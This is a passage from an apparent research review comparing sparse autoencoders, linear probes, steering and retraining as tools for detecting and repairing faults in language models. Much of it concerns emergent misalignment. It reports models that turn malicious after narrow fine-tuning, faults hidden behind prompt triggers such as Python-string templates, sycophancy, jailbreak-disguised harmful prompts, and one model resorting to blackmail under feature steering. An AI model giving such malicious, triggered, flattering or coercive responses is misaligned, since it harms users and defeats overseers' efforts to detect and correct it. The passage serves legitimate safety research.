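In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this expectation. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations from 4,046 prompts. The classifiers had to recognise harmful intent in a prompt, even when a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training) disguised it. The hardest test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with new jailbreaks. It also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

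An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. Classifiers using about 20 features could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind. But they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected them to do best. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

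Part of the problem is that the SAE discards information. When the researchers fitted a linear probe to the rebuilt activation $\hat h$ instead of the original $h$, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of the harmful-intent test. Other groups had also reported disappointing results on probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the few successes against proper baselines came from rather contrived tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions. Smith and colleagues still think SAEs have uses, but they don't expect them to transform interpretability and suspect the field has invested too much in them.

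Sam Marks, who worked on the contest to uncover a hidden objective, disputes part of this reasoning. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because a rule that uses few concepts is not necessarily the one that works on new texts. The team is now unsure whether an ideal SAE should win such a test, but still treats the gap as evidence against SAEs, since either the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE failed to learn it.

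*SynthSAEBench* (2026) helps with the second possibility because it generates activations from chosen features, so the right answer is known. Linear probes recognised the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best SAE reached about 0.88. The probes had a large advantage because they had labels for exactly these features, but an SAE can evidently do a mediocre job of recognising a concept that is certainly there.

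### The same comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, repeated the comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. For each task, they tried five standard types of classifier and kept the one that did best on validation data. When they added SAE classifiers to the candidates, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

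This was under easy conditions, with plenty of balanced data. The researchers then cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 per cent, or flipped up to half the labels. On average, SAEs made no meaningful difference in any of these conditions. On eight tasks with altered test texts, they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature recognised sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature responded to the English phrase rather than to the idea.

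Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifier used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the highest values on 60 datasets, SAEs beat the last-token baselines 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. When they added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to to the baselines, SAEs won 8.7 per cent of the time. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wanted SAEs to win but repeatedly found that encouraging results disappeared once they worked harder on the baseline.

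The choice of tokens may not explain every disagreement between studies. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that the studies favouring SAEs also differ from this one in their features, classifiers and baselines, so the positive and negative results do not necessarily contradict each other.

### Steering and prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, and the detection test included near misses, such as a relevant word used in a different sense.

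In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers pushed it towards the concept. A judge gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for including the concept ($a$), following the instruction ($b$) and fluency ($c$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which is taken as zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

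| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
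| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The two SAE rows suggest that many of the features were better than their descriptions. Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed about nine tenths of the gap to the best detector. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that picked out Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A developer searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. However, word counts did almost as well as the SAE features chosen with labelled examples, so these concepts can't have been very hard to detect.

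For steering, however, labelled examples did not improve the SAE's score, and the linear probe did worse than either SAE method, despite being nearly the best detector. A probe that reliably recognises the tutor's undeserved praise may therefore be a poor steering vector for removing it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the steering result was unfair to SAEs. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to tags that Stack Exchange users gave their posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score, though not to prompting. Some of the improvement probably comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. Because they kept only the best matches, their result shows that some features steer well, but a developer needs one for a particular fault. They also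 call feature steering a form of controlled damage and expect it to be less useful in production than in research.

Prompting's large lead on AxBench also may not carry over to repairs, because AxBench rewards a method for adding a concept to an answer, while a repair usually has to remove one. An instruction not to praise wrong answers might work for the tutor and is easy to try, but the learned habit stays in the weights and could return in a conversation where the instruction has less influence on the model.

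### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the study of neural networks has the same problem, and recommends running every method on copies of the network with random weights. If the method scores $T$ on the trained network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on $B$ random copies, the estimated p-value is

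$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The results also cast doubt on linear probes. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random copies. Random layers can preserve much of the information already in the words, which a probe can then detect.

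If a probe is only used to detect harmful prompts, it hardly matters which layer makes detection possible, but this matters a lot for diagnosis, because the probe's success doesn't show that the trained model computes the concept, let alone acts on it. SAEs have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

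Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the dictionary instead. They compared normally trained SAEs with others whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points (a cosine of at least 0.8). The restricted SAEs scored close to the normal ones on standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

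This control is less random than it sounds. A unit vector $u$ with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start $r$ can be written as

$$u = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,s,$$

where $s$ is any unit vector at right angles to $r$. Training is free to choose $s$, so the feature can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that the data favour. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like the one used here, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

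Completely fixed random directions are a stricter test. They explained 58 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for a normal SAE, and were clearly worse at editing facts. But at one sparsity setting, they matched the normal SAE at detecting a concept with a single feature (both scored 0.70). With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by luck. The single-feature detection score is therefore nearly useless as evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts, though the other measures do show some learning. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports that ten times as much training data raised the single-feature score only from 0.719 to 0.730.

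The tutor's developers could easily mistake chance for a real effect, as in the dead salmon example. Suppose they compare 65,000 SAE features before and after the update and count any change significant at the 1 per cent level. About 650 features would pass by chance, and someone looking for an explanation involving praise would probably find one among them. If they kept only the features that passed the same test on a second set of prompts, they would expect six or seven false positives.

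A separate experiment by Korznikov and colleagues is more worrying for debugging. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, normally a respectable result, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best recovered 43 per cent. They recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features, presumably because rare ones contribute little to the average error. An SAE is therefore most likely to miss the kind of fault a developer would want it to reveal, such as one that appears in one conversation in a thousand.

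### Discovery and detection

The most common defence of SAEs is that they can discover unknown concepts, as Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe can find only a concept that somebody already suspects, and the detection and steering tests did not measure whether SAEs could suggest new ones.

Some evidence suggests that SAEs help with discovery. Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference and others like it before comparing the classifiers, so the winning linear probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped to clean.

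Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a grammar dataset. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of its sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. Another feature led them to notice that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But they could also reach both conclusions by reading the texts to which logistic regression gave the highest scores. The SAE's one remaining advantage was that its single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled CoLA sentences than a probe trained on the wrong labels.

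The case for using SAEs for discovery has weakened in a similar way elsewhere. SAEs were among the successful tools in the hidden-objective contest, but Marks acknowledges that searching the training data by meaning turned out to be a good baseline. In AuditBench, SAEs helped expose one model's scepticism about AI regulation, but black-box tools exposed it more often. Whether SAEs suggest new causes better than an LLM reading the same texts is still largely untested.

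Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from a different situation, in which developers know the problem but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may use gender as a shortcut. If gender and profession always go together in the available data, more training on that data won't separate them. With an SAE, a person can find the features that concern gender and switch them off. This worked in an experiment that Marks helped to run, although deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. A commenter doubts that this situation is common, since a company willing to pay for interpretability could usually pay for better data. The commenter is clearly right about the tutor, because anyone can write a dialogue in which a pupil is wrong and gets a plain reply.

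### Newer dictionaries and single neurons

SAEs may also improve. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones were slightly better at detection, though the trend was not statistically significant. The most recent was the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Smith and colleagues singled it out as a hopeful sign. It was the best SAE in *SynthSAEBench*, but also one of the three that recovered less than a tenth of the features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues.

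*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its new SAE with an ordinary one on 113 labelled detection tasks, using five features at a time. The new SAE's AUROC was 0.004 lower, a tiny but statistically reliable difference. The comparison used only one pair of SAEs on a very small model, so it is weak evidence about larger ones. Still, the claim that better dictionaries will close the gap with probes remains unproven.

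In late 2026, some researchers began to question whether a dictionary is needed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds widely, developers could read the model's own neurons and avoid the SAE's reconstruction errors. These findings are evidence that neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had assumed, but not yet that reading them beats a linear probe at detection or finds the cause of a fault.

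### Choosing a tool for a fault

The main negative results come from tests of how well a method can recognise a concept that somebody has already named, or produce it on demand. A developer diagnosing a training fault starts with some odd behaviour and needs to name a cause that retraining then confirms. An SAE could do worse than other methods on every detection test and still be the first tool to reveal that cause.

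When developers can already describe a fault, the results are clear enough to act on, and no SAE is required. Developers should try an instruction first, fit a linear probe if they want to monitor live traffic, and use a direction they have tested by steering if they want to intervene in the activations.

For a fault that a developer can't describe, whether to use an SAE depends mostly on whether a suitable one already exists. Training one need not be expensive for a small model. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each of their SAEs on one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. Paying staff to read through the candidate features and check them against controls could easily cost more. A developer who already has an SAE trained on chats might reasonably spend an afternoon looking at which features changed, and treat any that look promising as ideas for the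 next behavioural test.

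## How much internal detail a fix needs

A tool that recognises a fault well may repair it badly, as AxBench showed with linear probes. Developers can repair a model with new training data alone, a single direction in its activations, a set of SAE features, or edits to a circuit or a group of weights. Each option takes more knowledge of the network than the one before. The extra knowledge is worth getting only if the repair then removes more of the fault or does less damage elsewhere. Researchers have tried most of these repairs on emergent misalignment, so it is the best fault to compare them on.

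### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate at 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48. When Betley's group trained on the same code but had the users ask for it as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The apparent intent behind the code therefore mattered as well as the code itself.

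In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One model trained to give wrong advice on car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and in models without safety training.

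Their explanation, like those considered for Gemini's inherited traits, relies on a persona. A malicious character learned in pretraining makes bad car advice more likely, so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the character and brings out the rest of its behaviour.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the test questions and the judge, so a fix that lowers the rate to 3 per cent in one study isn't necessarily better than one that lowers it to 10 per cent in another. Comparisons within a study are more reliable.

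### Retraining on better data

In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Its misalignment score fell to zero after 120 examples. A similar amount of training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent. The researchers already knew which internal features drove the misalignment, but they did not need that knowledge for the repair.

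The repair was incomplete despite the zero. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether such quick recoveries are real. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the rapid recovery was largely an effect of length, but their results better support the narrower claim that a retrained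 model has no lasting protection against more bad data.

A more serious problem is that the fault may remain even when the usual questions don't reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, over 80 times as many examples as OpenAI used in its repair. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

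Diluting the bad data had the same weakness. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the training set and ordinary chats the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when the Python template was added to them. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

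Developers who repair a model with good data should therefore test it on prompts that resemble the bad data. This is still a black-box test, but it works only if they know or can guess what the bad data looked like.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a related problem. Training Claude on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a misalignment test improved its score on that test, but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes the fault harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude's behaviour improved more widely when it was trained on documents about its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, or on stories about AIs that behave admirably. All of these repairs change only the training data.

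In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The agents' task was to improve scores on public benchmarks, so a method could succeed without explaining the fault. The result shows that trial and error can reduce faults that are easy to measure, but not whether access to internals would have helped. The experience with the ethical dilemmas is a reason to check such gains on tests not used in training.

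Developers can also change how long a model trains. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of the task performance. For commercial models whose intermediate checkpoints are unavailable, a lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance.

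Intervening much earlier, during pretraining, has been less successful. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on extra texts about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but after fine-tuning on bad advice they became misaligned, as did models trained without those texts.

### One direction

If emergent misalignment strengthens a general character, a single direction in the activations might be enough to control it. Soligo and others reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets develop similar directions for misalignment (cited by Rao and colleagues). Nadaf found the same for three Qwen models trained on medical, financial and sporting advice.

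The best-known directions of this kind are persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and other researchers introduced in 2025. The method needs only a written description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for an "evil" vector. A model answers the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. An LLM judge keeps the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect, and the vector is the difference between the average activations of the two sets of answers. This is again a difference-of-means direction, but the model writes the contrasting texts itself.

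Developers can use the vector to rank training data. Kowal's group compared one such method, projection difference, with influence functions. Developers can also subtract the vector from a trained model's activations, or add it to the activations during training.

Steering a finished model usually repairs it only partially. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty reduced this to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the steering method. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless examples worked better than a steering vector, though it also left a good deal of misalignment.

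Adding an evil vector during training is meant to make it unnecessary for the model itself to become evil. Suppose that bad advice is easiest to imitate when the activation has a component of 5 along the evil direction, and the original model has a component of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to supply the missing 4. If the developers add the 4 themselves, training doesn't push the weights to increase this component, and it returns to 1 when the developers remove the vector after training.

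Subtracting 4 during training would do the opposite. The component would start at −3, the weights would have to add 8, and the model would end up at 9 once the steering stopped. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that fits this. Steering a model away from the persona direction during training raised its misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, although they ran each condition only once.

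Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through the prompt. During training, developers add an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the bad examples. The bad answers then follow from the instruction, so training puts less pressure on the model's default character to change. Developers leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Kaczér and colleagues compared these methods with two others. One is a penalty for giving different next-token probabilities from the original model, known as a KL penalty. The other adds good examples equal to 5 per cent of the training data. They chose these examples by comparing the loss $L_{\text{mis}}$ that deliberately misaligned models have on an answer with the loss $L_{\text{al}}$ of the aligned model:

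$$s = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}.$$

An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, because $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents extreme scores. A misaligned model assigns low probability to high-scoring answers, so these answers counteract the bad character. The researchers removed refusals from the list because refusals made the model less coherent. The table averages their results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model over four kinds of bad data (code, legal, medical and security advice).

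| Method during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| Evil persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |

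The last column measures how well the model learned its assigned task, so a high figure is a success. A real developer who knew the advice was bad would delete it. The researchers wanted the model to keep learning it because this strictly tests whether a defence stops the spread without preventing the model from learning the advice.

The persona vector and the selected examples prevented about 95 per cent of the broad misalignment. The vector left the model more coherent, while the examples interfered less with the trained task. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.0 per cent means little. The inoculation prompt worked better on a 32-billion-parameter model.

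The methods differed more on harmless tasks. Reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on school maths from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, probably because the vector worsened the model's own answers, which it trains on in reinforcement learning. Inoculation prompting and added examples did no harm in this test, and the KL penalty did little. However, the KL penalty stopped a model from learning arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings.

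Inoculation can also leave a conditional fault. Dubiński and colleagues found that the inoculation prompt itself triggers misalignment in the finished model, as do harmless prompts of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model had trained on its own answers or on answers with written reasoning. This matters because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its commercial models.

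Persona vectors have side effects that a test of general knowledge may miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added vectors for sycophancy and hallucination while training three models on data with those traits. Scores for knowledge and coherence hardly changed. But in the largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the sycophancy vector raised compliance with unsafe requests from 42 to 59 per cent on one safety benchmark. A second benchmark showed no overall change, and results improved on a third. Sycophancy fell only to 76 per cent in that model, but to 28 per cent in a Llama model.

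In the larger Qwen model, the hallucination vector reduced the success of harmful requests on one benchmark from 91 to 6 per cent, but hallucination remained at 70 per cent. The vector had a larger effect on harmful compliance, which it wasn't meant to change, than on hallucination. This side effect was welcome here because the training data had weakened the model's refusals. These results also come from single runs, but they show why the tutor's developers would need to test for more than praise.

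Nadaf removed the evil character's directions from the activations, instead of adding to them, throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. To find these directions, he had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers under a reckless and a cautious system prompt, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Because the words were the same, the differences came from how the model represented the speaker. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and other researchers proposed in 2025, similarly uses interpretability to constrain training.

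In Nadaf's experiment, removing selected directions cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. But the model also learned none of the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf scored both misalignment and learning of the bad advice on the same alignment scale, so anything that improved the answers overall would reduce both. The experiment therefore can't show whether the repair removed the misalignment specifically or the ability to play any bad character.

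Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the directions from an already misaligned model, only 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared. The directions seem to matter more while the misalignment is forming than afterwards.

### Sets of features

Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to look for the character directly. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most. They then steered the model with each one and selected the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest, which they named the toxic persona feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

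Subtracting the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on a model trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI warns that adding a single vector can be a "blunt instrument", because strong steering sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models. Steering single features brought the misaligned models' rates of misalignment nearly back to their original levels. The researchers traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

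OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that bad advice had weakened. One of them is most active at the start of the assistant's reply, and steering with it makes answers clearer and more practical. Restoring this one feature brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Steering with any other feature that re-aligned the models increased incoherence. This may be the cleanest repair of a finished model by steering, and it uses only one direction, which the SAE helped identify.

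Wang and colleagues say that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods of finding directions. They acknowledge that the task was relatively easy, because they already knew what the fault was and had a copy of the model from before it appeared.

The toxic persona feature may also have revealed a fault that the tests missed. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues later found that models trained with 5 per cent insecure code misbehave when a prompt asks for a Python string. The two groups mixed in different harmless data, so the comparison isn't exact, but the feature may have been responding to a fault that appears only with certain prompts.

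Comparing activations can miss the features that matter, because a feature can change a lot without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate each feature's effect on a particular answer instead. This requires only the faulty model. Let $a$ be the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activation. The estimated increase in loss from resetting the feature to its average is

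$$\delta_i = -(g\cdot d_i)\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

If the gradient along the feature is −0.2 and the feature's activation is 3 against an average of 1, then $\delta_i$ is 0.4. Resetting the feature to its average would make the answer less likely, so the feature helped to produce it. A feature already at its average scores zero, however large its gradient. The researchers take each feature's score on a bad answer and subtract its score on a good answer to the same prompt, which cancels much of what the two answers have in common.

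The method used 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on inaccurate health information to select the 100 highest-scoring features. This set contained more features that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the set of 100 features whose activity had changed most. The method also did better on a second fault, more like the tutor's, in which a model validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

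The same feature ranked first for both faults. Increasing it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. It responds most strongly to heated political writing, and steering with it makes the model's replies provocative and aggressive. Few people would have guessed that such a feature was linked to flattery, so this is a good example of an SAE suggesting an unexpected cause. But suppressing the feature might also affect harmless political writing. The experiment compared only two ways of choosing SAE features, so it doesn't show whether a plain difference of means between the good and bad answers would have steered the model just as well.

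Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a set of features to prevent the fault. They selected 20 features that could both cause misalignment in a normal Llama model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For features that increase with misalignment, it is

$$\lambda \sum_k \text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. The penalty is zero unless training raises a feature above its original level. A mirrored term covers features that misalignment weakens.

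Penalising features chosen from a model trained on bad financial advice reduced emergent misalignment across six kinds of bad data, by 93 per cent on average. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4 per cent. Penalising random features had no effect, and choosing features only by how much they had changed worked less well than testing them by steering. With a similar loss of performance on the trained task, the method prevented more misalignment than inoculation prompting, persona vectors, a KL penalty or steering after training.

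This is the best evidence here that a set of features can beat a single direction. However, the comparison did not include the selected good examples, which had similar success in the study by Kaczér and colleagues without measurably reducing performance on the trained task. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't tell from them which method is better. Both methods require deliberately misaligned models to prepare the defence, but the selected examples need neither an SAE nor hundreds of steering tests.

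The penalty also stopped working when training continued for several epochs (passes through the data). Misalignment gradually returned, even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring. It disappeared when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's while the trained model wrote its answers, so the signal was still passing through the layer. They also found new features there that could steer the model. Training had apparently produced another representation of the same character, which the list of 20 features didn't cover. Adding the new features to the list reduced the misalignment but didn't eliminate it.

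### Located weights

Locating a behaviour in a model doesn't necessarily show where to change it. In 2023, Hase and other researchers found that the layers where a fact appears to be stored did not predict the layers where editing it works best. Editing weights therefore may not be more precise than steering, even though it changes the model permanently and in a chosen place.

Nadaf found a similar gap for emergent misalignment. Removing the persona directions from the activations during training had prevented the misalignment completely, but removing them from the weight updates had almost no effect. The misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 per cent without the change.

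Nadaf also tried three edits to models that had finished training, and none removed the fault. In one, he subtracted the persona component from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. That component was 0.3 per cent of the total change, so there was little to remove. In another, he prevented certain weights from writing along the persona directions. When he then injected the evil character into the edited model, the misbehaviour began at the same dose as before. When he extracted the persona directions again, about 97 per cent of what he found lay in the space he had tried to clear.

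These failures don't rule out editing weights. All three edits translated the activation directions into weights in the same simple way, and Nadaf found that the result overlapped with the weight changes that caused the misalignment only about as much as expected by chance. He located those changes separately but did not try to edit them after training. Blocking them during training lowered the rate of misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, and badly damaged the model's ability to portray a bad character on request.

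### What a circuit could add

A direction shows what a model represents, while a circuit can also show what activates that representation and what it affects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 gives evidence that this helps in choosing a feature. It describes two features that both respond to the word "green". When the researchers suppressed the first, the model said that grass is red. Suppressing the second didn't change that answer, but it did change the model's answer when they asked for green's hexadecimal colour code. The first feature connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to later features for writing colour codes.

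The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and had it predict which one in each group would change a given answer. They scored the position of the correct feature from 0 (ranked first) to 1 (ranked last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With the usual feature descriptions, the score was 0.446, barely better than chance. Adding each feature's later connections improved it to 0.355. In a separate test, several features related to desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on that desperation. That feature was also the only one that made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail when increased.

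This work is preliminary and uses few examples, and the improvement is modest. Developers with five candidate features could just steer with each one, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. Connections would be more useful with thousands of candidates, although the attribution method of Dupre la Tour and Mossing can also narrow such a list with little compute.

In these experiments, circuit information helps to choose a feature, but the intervention is still ordinary steering. Researchers likewise traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong multiple-choice answers to particular attention heads but mostly corrected them by steering against one feature. None of the work on emergent misalignment described here repairs a model by editing a circuit, though Wang and colleagues suggest that circuit-level analysis may be needed to understand how the persona features produce particular behaviours.

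In principle, a circuit edit could remove only the tutor's undeserved praise, but a coarser method could do this too. If a probe can detect when the pupil is wrong, the developers can subtract the praise direction only in the tutor's replies to wrong answers.

A circuit would have a clearer advantage if the developers didn't know what triggers the fault. A model that misbehaves only when it has to write a Python string looks normal on most prompts, and a probe for the trigger or extra training data won't help much until someone thinks of Python strings. The connections leading into the toxic persona feature might reveal the trigger, along with others nobody had guessed. Researchers could test this by planting a fault with several triggers, giving some investigators the circuit and others only chat, probes and steering, and counting how many triggers each group finds and removes.

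## Case reports from commercial models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers either planted the fault or could reproduce it at will. Companies that sell AI models also have to deal with unintended faults, in products built by many teams from far more data, and they sometimes publish accounts of how they found the cause. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, but they show which tools developers use to debug real products.

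### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

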